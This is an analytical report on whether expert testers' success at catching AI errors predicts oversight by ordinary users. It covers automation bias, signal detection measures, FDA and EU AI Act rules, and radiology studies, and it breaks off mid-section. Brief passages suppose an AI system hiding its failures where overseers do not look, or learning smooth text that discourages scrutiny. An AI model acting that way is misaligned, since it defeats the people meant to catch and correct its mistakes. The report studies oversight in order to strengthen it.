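# Does Oversight by Expert Testers Predict Oversight by Ordinary Users?

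## What is tested before release, and what is inferred about users

In human oversight of an AI system, a person reviews the system's outputs or actions and can reject or correct them. Developers and regulators often call this person the human in the loop. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. People in many fields increasingly regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). How well it works depends on how many of the system's mistakes the person catches.

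Three groups of people review AI outputs. Trained evaluators are paid to judge outputs according to instructions. They include red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, and raters, who score or compare its answers. Domain experts are qualified in the subject of the output, as a radiologist is in reading scans. Ordinary users use the system for their own purposes. They haven't been trained to check it and often know little about the subject, which may be why they asked. In this report, expert testers are the evaluators and domain experts who test a system before release. After release, ordinary users do most of the checking.

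Writing on AI oversight has mostly focused on experts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the typical overseer as a domain expert or someone trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate and require an organisation to designate and train its overseers. By that definition, a person who asks a chatbot about a rash is not an overseer. Yet Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on such users. Chatbot companies tell users to double-check the answers, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) stop to ask the user for approval.

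Inferring that users will catch faults because testers caught them means generalizing from a sample to a population, as surveys do. But the testers come from a different population than the users and were doing a different job.

### Claims about people who check

In medicine, a claim of this kind has legal consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs that advise clinicians are exempt. One of the four conditions is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on it. The FDA recommends that developers disclose the program's inputs, its method and the results of its validation studies to make this review possible. It mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases, and the condition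 sets no minimum share of bad recommendations that clinicians must catch. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it.

OpenAI made a bolder claim about ordinary users in January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025), its safety report, describes a trial of the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 mistakes, five of them possibly severe or hard to undo, including emailing the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI then had the model ask for confirmation before finalising actions such as purchases. On a set of 607 risky tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation,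 and OpenAI estimated that the confirmations reduced risk by about 90%.

The 92% figure describes the model's behavior and doesn't show whether a user who sees the request will spot the wrong address in the email. If confirmations alone account for the 90% figure, users must stop about 98% of the mistakes shown to them (0.90 / 0.92). Vetted red-teamers in twenty countries also tested Operator, but their task was to get around the model's safeguards, which is different from shopping with it and noticing the wrong item in the basket. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, still has a separate section on user confirmations.

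With chatbots, developers make the inference from raters to users earlier, during training. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual procedure, in which human raters state which outputs they prefer and developers train the model on those preferences. This makes sense only if the outputs raters approve of are good for the people who will later read them. AISI lists reasons to doubt this, including raters' limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, and gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. A fault that a rater misses may do more harm than one that a user misses, because training may teach the model to repeat it.

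### Automation bias

Any assessment of these claims has to account for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to rely on its lack of warnings, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center.

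Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. On six of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce the event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (a 59% catch rate), compared with 0.18 (97%) for students without it. Six other times, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and all but one of them followed at least one.

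Over all 100 events, the students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to 88.67 on average, against 83.68 for the others. A system can therefore improve people's overall results while making them worse at catching its failures, and a trial that reports only the overall result will not show the second effect.

### Looking, noticing and acting

To catch a fault a person must look at the output, notice that something is wrong with it and then do something about it. The probability of a catch is the product of the three:

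$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{look}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{notice})$$

The upright bar means "given". Each step can fail for its own reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a failure of looking called approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation requests and approve them without scrutiny. Noticing depends partly on what the screen shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's general plan and so cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, however attentive the user is. To act, Gaube and colleagues point out, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a way to do so without too much burden.

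Modest differences at each step multiply into a large one. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Person | Look | Notice, given look | Act, given notice | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tester | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary user | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.084 |
| User with the tester's eye for faults | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| User who checks every output | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

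In this example, the tester catches nine times as many faults as the user. Expertise, in the narrow sense of being able to see a fault when looking for one, accounts for a factor of only two. Looking more often accounts for a factor of 3.3, and acting more often on the faults found accounts for the remaining 1.4. With these numbers, getting users to look would do more good than giving them an expert's knowledge. Real numbers might reverse that, but a test that instructs everyone to examine every output can't show whether they do, because it removes the difference in how often people look.

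Filling in the formula with averages from separate studies can give the wrong catch rate. Suppose half of all users always look and notice 70% of faults when they do, while the other half look a tenth of the time and then notice 10%. If everyone acts on what they notice, the true catch rate is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.36. Multiplying the average rate of looking from usage data, 0.55, by the average rate of noticing from a laboratory where everybody had to look, 0.40, gives only 0.22. The rate of noticing has to come from the people who look when they don't have to.

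In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured noticing errors and acting on them separately. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten dimensions without help. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had planted errors among the AI's scores, each at least two points away from the original score. The experts did not know about the planted errors, but their instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify.

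The experts often noticed the planted errors. Their average agreement was 2.73 for the 26 valid planted errors and 3.85 for sound outputs. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well ratings separate two groups, was 0.77. This means the experts rated a randomly chosen planted error below a randomly chosen sound output about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they revised their own scores almost as often after a sound output (17% of cases) as after a planted error (21%).

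The twelve experts had scored the video before seeing the AI's score, so when that score was a planted error, keeping their own was usually the right response, not a failure to act. But their revisions and their agreement ratings support different conclusions about oversight. A researcher who saw only the revisions would have concluded that the experts could barely tell good AI scores from bad ones, while the agreement ratings alone would not have shown how little the experts would change their scores. Claims about oversight need the measure that matches the action people will take in use, such as cancelling the payment.

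The experts did not notice every error, either. In one video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts, working without the AI, accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They had experience in teaching but were not experts in biology, and one of them mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge the explanation.

### Sensitivity and willingness to object

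Dong and colleagues counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as a detection. By that measure, the experts objected to 44% of faulty outputs (the catch rate) and 10% of sound outputs (the false alarm rate). The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a person who rejects everything catches every fault.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for oversight, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies it in two online experiments on how people validate information that an AI has extracted. The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty outputs give more on average,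 but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the catch rate, FA is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve:

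$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.13 and c is 0.72. A d′ of zero would mean that they could not tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The positive c means that they needed fairly strong evidence before they objected, though part of it reflects the researchers' choice to count only ratings of 1 and 2 as objections. Reviewers who were no more skilled (the same d′) but had a neutral threshold would have caught 71% of the errors instead of 44%, and would have objected to 29% of the sound outputs instead of 10%.

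The distinction between d′ and the threshold matters for transfer, meaning whether a result from one group and setting holds in another. Knowledge of the subject mostly affects d′, while the threshold can move with instructions, the trouble involved in objecting, and how common faults are. A tester whose job is to find faults has reason to set a low threshold, but a user who wants to get the tickets booked might set a high one even if they could spot faults as well as the tester.

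How likely an objection is to be right also depends on how common faults are (their base rate). Roughly a quarter of the outputs in the EduPanel analysis were planted errors, and at the rates above, about 59% of objections would be right. If only one output in 100 were faulty, the same reviewer would make about four correct objections and 99 wrong ones in 1,000 outputs. Few people would keep objecting for long if they were wrong that often. AISI adds that it is hard to stay attentive when nearly all outputs are fine.

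### Transfer as a weighted sum

The catch rate that a system will have in use is an average over everyone who uses it. Divide the faults that people will meet into classes, by the kind of user and the setting. If $C_i$ is the catch rate in class $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of all faults that turn up there, then

$$C_{\text{deployed}} = \sum_i w_i C_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each group is weighted by its share of faults, not its share of users. A small group that uses the system all day, or asks questions the system gets wrong, therefore gets more weight than its size alone would give it.

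In another invented example, doctors using a medical chatbot at work encounter 5% of its faults and catch 76% of those. Patients who compare its answers with another source encounter 25% and catch 30% of those. Patients who read the answer once and act on it encounter the other 70%, and nobody has tested how many they catch. The two tested groups contribute 0.05 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.113, to the overall catch rate. The untested group could contribute anything from 0 to 0.70, so the catch rate in deployment is between 11% and 81%. Testing another thousand doctors would make the 76% more precise but would barely narrow that range.

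The classes should also account for the kind of fault. The EduPanel experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Dong and colleagues discarded candidate errors that took outside knowledge to recognise and those the experts did not clearly agree on, so their 44% rate applies only to faults that a careful viewer could verify from the video. A test with large, checkable faults can overstate the catch rate even for the people who took it.

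When data are missing, an assumption can narrow the range. If we assume that hurried patients catch no more of the errors than doctors do, the upper limit in the chatbot example falls from 81% to about 65%. The range is still wide, and the assumption is already a claim about how experts and users compare.

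## Four views on whether expert results carry over

People who build, regulate or study AI systems make different assumptions about how experts and users compare, and few state them outright. Judging by what they write and do, they hold roughly four views. Some treat expert results as a guide to what users will do, after allowing for differences between the groups. Some accept only tests on the people who will use the system. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, expect working conditions to matter more than who is doing the work. Others would rather not make safety depend on anyone's vigilance. The views overlap, and a person can hold one about radiology software and another about chatbots.

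### Expert results carry over with a margin

The case for expert tests is that people who know a subject best should catch the most errors in outputs about it, since nobody can reject a wrong dose without some idea of the right one. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that judging the risks of models' outputs takes more knowledge as the models become more capable. Even a study of ordinary users needs experts to establish which outputs were wrong.

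Companies also have practical reasons to use expert testers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how the company works with outside domain experts to assess a model's capabilities and risks. The company can turn their findings into automated tests and rerun them on every later model. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For several months, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of safety training. A company could not easily give unfinished versions to the public just to get a representative sample of users.

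OpenAI has also used experts to stand in for novices. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how specialists tried their own biological scenarios on versions of OpenAI's models that refuse no request. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and someone less experienced. OpenAI wanted to know whether a novice could do dangerous work with the model's help, rather than whether a novice would notice its mistakes. But the inference has the same form, because it relies on experts' opinions about novices instead of observing novices. If the experts misjudge what beginners find hard, a panel of experts won't reveal the error.

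The FDA gives the most careful version of this view in its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) says that a field test, which evaluates the software in actual clinical conditions, may be impractical when a disease is rare. If five in every 1,000 people screened had the disease, a study would need 20,000 people to include 100 cases. The FDA therefore accepts a reader study as "a possible surrogate for a field test". In a reader study, clinicians interpret old images that include a higher share of abnormal cases than a clinic would see. Typically the same clinicians read the images with and without the software, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. It also recommends calculating the catch rate from explicit decisions, such as whether to call the patient back,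 rather than from ratings. This avoids the problem in EduPanel, where the experts' ratings and revisions supported different conclusions.

The FDA says the readers should be representative of the clinicians who will use the software, and that developers should expect the extra abnormal cases to change how readers perform. It also acknowledges that a laboratory can't easily duplicate a clinic. Because the people in the test and the clinic belong to the same profession, the FDA's practice supports carrying results from one setting to another, but not from radiologists to patients.

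Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where organisations comply, the people who oversee the system after release should resemble the experts who tested it. This requirement doesn't apply to someone using a chatbot at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Mitchell and colleagues object that, even for trained staff, governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

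None of these texts quantifies the margin. To subtract one from an expert result, a developer would have to know roughly how many faults users catch as a fraction of what experts catch, and that fraction would have to be fairly stable across systems. Suppose experts catch 80% of system A's faults and 60% of system B's. If users always caught a quarter as many as experts, they would catch 20% and 15%, and a developer comparing the two on catch rates would be right to prefer A. But anyone might be able to see B's faults, such as a wrong total on a bill, while A's take a pharmacist to spot. Users might then catch 8% of A's faults and 30% of B's, and the developer would be wrong to choose A based on the expert test.

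### The upper-bound argument

A more modest argument for expert tests does without the margin. If a careful expert misses a fault, an untrained user in a hurry will probably miss it too, so the experts' catch rate sets a ceiling on the users' catch rate:

$$0 \le C_{\text{user}} \le C_{\text{expert}}$$

If experts' results set an upper limit on users' results, an expert test is useful when experts do badly. If experts catch 5% of some kind of fault, users catch at most 5%, and the developer knows that human review will miss nearly all of them. If experts catch 95%, users could catch anywhere from 0% to 95%, so the developer learns almost nothing. On this argument, an expert test can show that oversight by users will fail but not that it will work, which is what a developer about to release a system usually wants to show.

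Expert results set a ceiling on user oversight only if experts are at least as likely as users to look, notice faults and act on them, and if both groups encounter the same faults.

Users sometimes notice what experts can't, because they know facts about their own case. A patient knows she is allergic to penicillin, but a doctor testing a chatbot with a written scenario that omits the allergy has no reason to object when it recommends the drug. Likewise, someone whose agent addresses an email to the wrong Anna knows which Anna they meant. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that red-teamers don't always represent the public and may leave out important considerations. Experts may also lack the relevant expertise. A biology teacher might have caught the DNA mistake that all twelve EduPanel experts accepted. The sample was also small.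 If the true catch rate were 22%, all twelve would still miss the mistake about one time in 20.

A user may also have more reason than a tester to check for mistakes, since the tester's flight is pretend and the user would lose a real fare by booking the wrong day.

A user can beat the experts' catch rate without any skill by objecting more often. Someone who rejected half of all outputs at random would catch 50% of the faults, compared with 44% for the EduPanel experts, but would also reject half of the sound outputs. Expert performance is therefore more plausible as a ceiling on users' sensitivity (d′) than on their raw catch rate, though users with private knowledge can exceed the experts' d′ too.

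The public has also found faults that testers missed. The *International Scientific Report* gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, which seem to have escaped the developers' initial tests. This can happen simply because there are so many users, even if almost every one of them misses the fault. If each user has a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users notices it is above 99.99%. Later users benefit if that person reports the fault and the developer fixes it, but about 990 of the 1,000 will already have missed it.

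The assumption that both groups meet the same faults is weakest when the system answers questions, because the answer depends partly on what the person asks. A doctor testing a chatbot mentions the stiff neck along with the headache, but a patient may leave it out and get a reassuring answer. Because the doctor never saw that answer, the doctor's catch rate doesn't set an upper limit on how often patients catch that fault.

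### Only tests on real users count

This is the main argument researchers at Oxford give for testing on the public. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi, Rebecca Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which members of the public used chatbots to make medical decisions. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed and struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both. Mahdi compares AI systems to new medicines, which regulators don't approve without clinical trials, and calls for "rigorous testing with diverse, real users". The comparison is apt in one respect, because a medicine can work well when a nurse gives it and badly when patients take it at home and miss doses, and only a trial that includes missed doses will show the difference.

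Another group reached a similar position from work with professionals. It developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI tool when the tool does well, poorly and very badly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) sets out the group's three rules. Developers should test the AI together with people, because its signals change how people think. They should examine the cases where the AI fails separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. And since no test will find every failure, they should help people recognise and recover from the ones that testing misses, rather than rely on patching the ones it finds.

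They base the first rule on studies in which neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes. If that holds generally, a developer who tests with a panel of veterans can't assume that everyone else will do somewhat worse; other users might even do better.

The Oxford study uses "real users" to mean members of the public, while Joint Activity Testing uses it to mean the professionals who will work with the tool. Both call for test participants who match the people who will use the tool after release, but neither kind of study observed real use. The Oxford participants worked through scenarios written by doctors, so they didn't have symptoms of their own or the private knowledge that comes with them. The nurses and nursing students in the largest Joint Activity Test reviewed historical cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems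 in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, finds that research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI in real settings.

The obvious objection is cost, and the developers of Joint Activity Testing grant that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests. A chatbot company may also replace its model within months of a trial, whereas a medicine stays the same. Rare faults require very large studies, which is the problem that led the FDA to accept reader studies. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault and each participant reads 20 answers, researchers need 5,000 participants to observe 100 encounters with it. Planting the fault would save time, but it would be hard to justify deliberately giving people dangerous advice about their own illness. Researchers who accepted only evidence from real users in real use would therefore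 have the least evidence, before release, about the most serious faults. Under the upper-bound argument, expert results are useful only as a warning when experts fail, and these researchers would lose that warning too.

### The setting decides more than the person

The oldest of the four views comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system less closely than they should. Researchers had mostly treated the two problems as separate, but Parasuraman and Manzey traced both largely to attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affected novices and experts. Simple practice didn't remove complacency,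 and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

If attention is the main constraint, much of the difference between testers and users may come from the test conditions. Testers have a quiet room, one task and an instruction to look for faults. A radiologist with a full list of patients and a ringing phone has none of these, nor does someone booking a holiday during a meeting. On the human-factors view, unlike the view that tests need real users, testing experts under users' conditions should predict users' results better than testing users who do nothing but check in a laboratory.

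The FDA's guidance gives this view some support. It lists factors that may affect how clinicians perform with software that marks images, including when the marks appear (while the clinician is reading or afterwards), what they look like and how many there are. Only one item on the list, the clinician's knowledge of what the software is supposed to mark, concerns the person. Using an AI agent inherently divides the user's attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging whether those actions are accurate and safe, and foreseeing their consequences.

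Finding a bias in both groups doesn't show that it is equally strong in both. If experts followed bad advice 20% of the time and novices 60%, both would show automation bias, and expertise would still prevent two thirds of the errors. The person also matters in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which attributes complacency and bias to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automated system.

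Their review also predates chatbots, which may matter. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students could check the aid against instruments that were always right, so anyone who looked could catch the fault. A patient who reads a chatbot's claim that two drugs are safe together has no such instrument on the screen. Suppose a user who examines that claim has a 2% chance of noticing that it is wrong, and always acts on what they notice. If users went from examining 30% of such answers to examining all of them, the catch rate would rise from 0.6% to 2%. The setting could well decide most of the outcome when anyone who looks can see the fault, but paying attention doesn't give users knowledge they lack.

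### Safety should not rest on users' vigilance

Ben Green of the University of Michigan would question why anyone's safety should depend on the catch rate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, relying on that oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, which gives officials a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the error. Some of the policies require overseers to have competence and authority, but that doesn't show that the overseers catch errors. Hindi (2025) quotes Green in *Green*, a university news item, as adding that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

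Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. People could still oversee the algorithm, provided that their oversight had been tested. Green also reverses the usual inference by treating laboratory tests on laypeople as a first step towards predicting how professionals will behave.

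His argument concerns officials who decide about benefits or bail. These officials have at least some training and a duty to check, so if they fail, the upper-bound argument gives little reason to expect ordinary users to do better. His remedy is harder to apply to ordinary users. A government agency can hold a public review before it adopts an algorithm, but no comparable body reviews a chatbot before someone uses it on their phone.

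Some developers of AI agents have come to rely less on users for reasons of their own. In 2026 Anthropic, whose users had been approving nearly everything, added a mode to its coding agent Claude Code that replaces many approval prompts with automated checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* starts from the premise that humans can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and fewer approvals once an agent has shown that it is reliable. This test of reliability measures the agent's performance and not the user's oversight, so an agent could gain freedom by making fewer errors even while its user caught a smaller share of them.

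Automated checks reduce the harm caused by the gap between experts and users, but they don't remove the gap. At the illustrative catch rates of 76% for an expert tester and 8.4% for an ordinary user, 24 of 100 faulty actions would get past the expert and about 92 would get past the user if there were no automated checks. If an automated check first stopped 90 of the 100, about two would get past the expert and nine would get past the user. A developer who assumed that users perform like experts would still underestimate the number of faulty actions that get through by a factor of nearly four, but the error would be about seven actions instead of 68. This calculation assumes that the ten remaining faults are no harder to spot than the others. If the check removes the obvious ones, the expert and the user will both catch a smaller share of the rest.

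Mitchell and colleagues agree that human oversight of agents is failing but want to support the people who do it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator has to take over in the hardest cases. Mitchell and colleagues see the same thing happening with agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They don't think developers can solve the problem through testing. Agents are meant to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take, and thorough tests of long tasks cost more than most organisations can afford. Someone therefore has to be able to judge what the agent is doing as it works.

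Their paper lists ways to help. Some make people think before they approve. An interface can have users record their own decision before they see the agent's, or ask them at a risky moment what assumption their approval rests on. Others use people's attention sparingly, for instance by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it all for review. Organisations can plant known errors and give people who miss them a break or more training. They can also watch for approvals that keep getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, rotate staff, and have staff regularly do the task without AI so that they remember how.

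Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent's user must authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that users rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. The third is that well-aligned systems won't need oversight. They reply that the methods developers use to align models depend partly on human approval. They warn that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and developers train on those approvals, models could learn to produce smooth text that discourages scrutiny.

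Much of the inventory, such as rotating overseers and sending them on courses, requires an employer and so can't be applied to someone planning a holiday. Ordinary users also can't follow the recommendation that whoever oversees an output shouldn't benefit from its approval, because a user who wants the tickets always benefits. The measures that remain for people at home mainly concern interface design, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce their overreliance. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that users can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. This conclusion fits both sides of the dispute. Since users can't arrange these conditions themselves, Passi and Singh want the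 companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight.

Green therefore agrees with Mitchell and colleagues more than it first appears. Both would take responsibility off the individual, and both want evidence about how well people oversee. They differ on how much good support can help. If pauses, planted errors and better screens raised users' catch rate from 8% to 60%, there would be a strong case for keeping users in the loop, but an increase to only 12% would leave Green's argument almost unchanged. The inventory doesn't settle this because it lists measures and reasons to expect them to help, but doesn't measure their combined effect for people who oversee agents.

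### Where the views part

Six disagreements about facts lie behind the four views:

- Whether expertise protects. Anyone who relies on expert tests needs knowledge to make a large difference to the catch rate. The developers of Joint Activity Testing found that experience was a poor guide to who recovers from AI mistakes.
- Whether the setting outweighs the person. Comparing experts in a laboratory with users at home can't settle it, because both things change at once. The clearest evidence would come from putting both groups in both settings.
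- Whether users want the fault caught. The four views mostly take for granted that a user who could see a fault would be glad to. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that were more sycophantic. A tester has less reason to enjoy being told that a stranger's business plan is brilliant.
- Whether deliberate deception changes the comparison. An accidental error doesn't depend on who is checking. A system that could predict what its overseer would leave unexamined might hide its failures there, and could do so differently with a tester and with a user.
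- Whether aids close the gap. If a second AI system or a better interface lets a layperson see what an expert sees, expert results become a better guide to users. If people trust the aid as uncritically as they trusted the original output, it adds another source of automation bias.
- Whether practice improves oversight. Users might learn a system's weak points over months and overtake testers who saw it for a week. Mitchell and colleagues expect the reverse, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency.

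## How often professionals catch wrong AI advice in their own field

Anyone who relies on expert tests assumes that people who know a subject can tell when an AI is wrong about it. Experiments on doctors, teachers and pilots partly support this assumption. Training in the exact task seems to lower the miss rate (the share of faults that a reviewer lets through), and in one study the better-trained doctors missed about 80% fewer faults. But the results mostly suggest that the remaining misses are still too common to make a system safe.

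### Experience with the task itself

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. The researchers chose the suggestions but presented them as an AI's, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among radiologists with moderate experience, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

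When the suggestions were correct, the three groups scored within three points of each other, so a test with only correct suggestions would have made experience look almost irrelevant. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the beginners, but more than half of the veterans' ratings were still wrong. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI's effects on doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and treats evidence from simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs confirmation.

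Training made a much larger difference in a newer and narrower comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They all worked through the same number of fictional cases, 15 each. ChatGPT wrote the cases as text reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every resident saw sound estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others, and chose the next step for each case, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

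Early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. In cancer cases, a falsely low estimate cut early-stage residents' correct decisions from 92% to 48%, while advanced residents, if anything, did slightly better with it.

The table gives sensitivity (d′) for both experiments, counting a correct answer after wrong advice as a catch and an incorrect answer after sound advice as a false alarm. This measure is approximate, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong category but picks another wrong one is counted as missing the fault.

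| Group | Correct after sound advice | Correct after wrong advice | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |
| Atman and colleagues, early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.6 |
| Atman and colleagues, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 2.6 |

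In the mammogram experiment, early-stage residents made errors after correct AI suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Advanced residents could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. If they had simply distrusted the AI, they would have lost accuracy on the cases where it was right. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was correct and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among the early-stage residents.

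But the residents had an easier job than the radiologists. The reports described each finding in words, so the residents didn't have to spot it in an image. The wrong estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points. A resident who knew what the finding usually means could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit it.

### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

Doctors may also fall for wrong advice because they don't expect it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had reason to expect it, because they had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of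 the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group they were marking, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

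The second group's averages mix three faulty recommendations with three sound ones, so they understate the effect of a faulty one. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group got about 62% of the faulty cases right (90.5 − 2 × 14.4). According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never opened the advice couldn't be misled by it, so those who read it probably did worse than 62%.

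The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it measured how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, a form of cognitive forcing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 physicians and final-year medical students in Germany.

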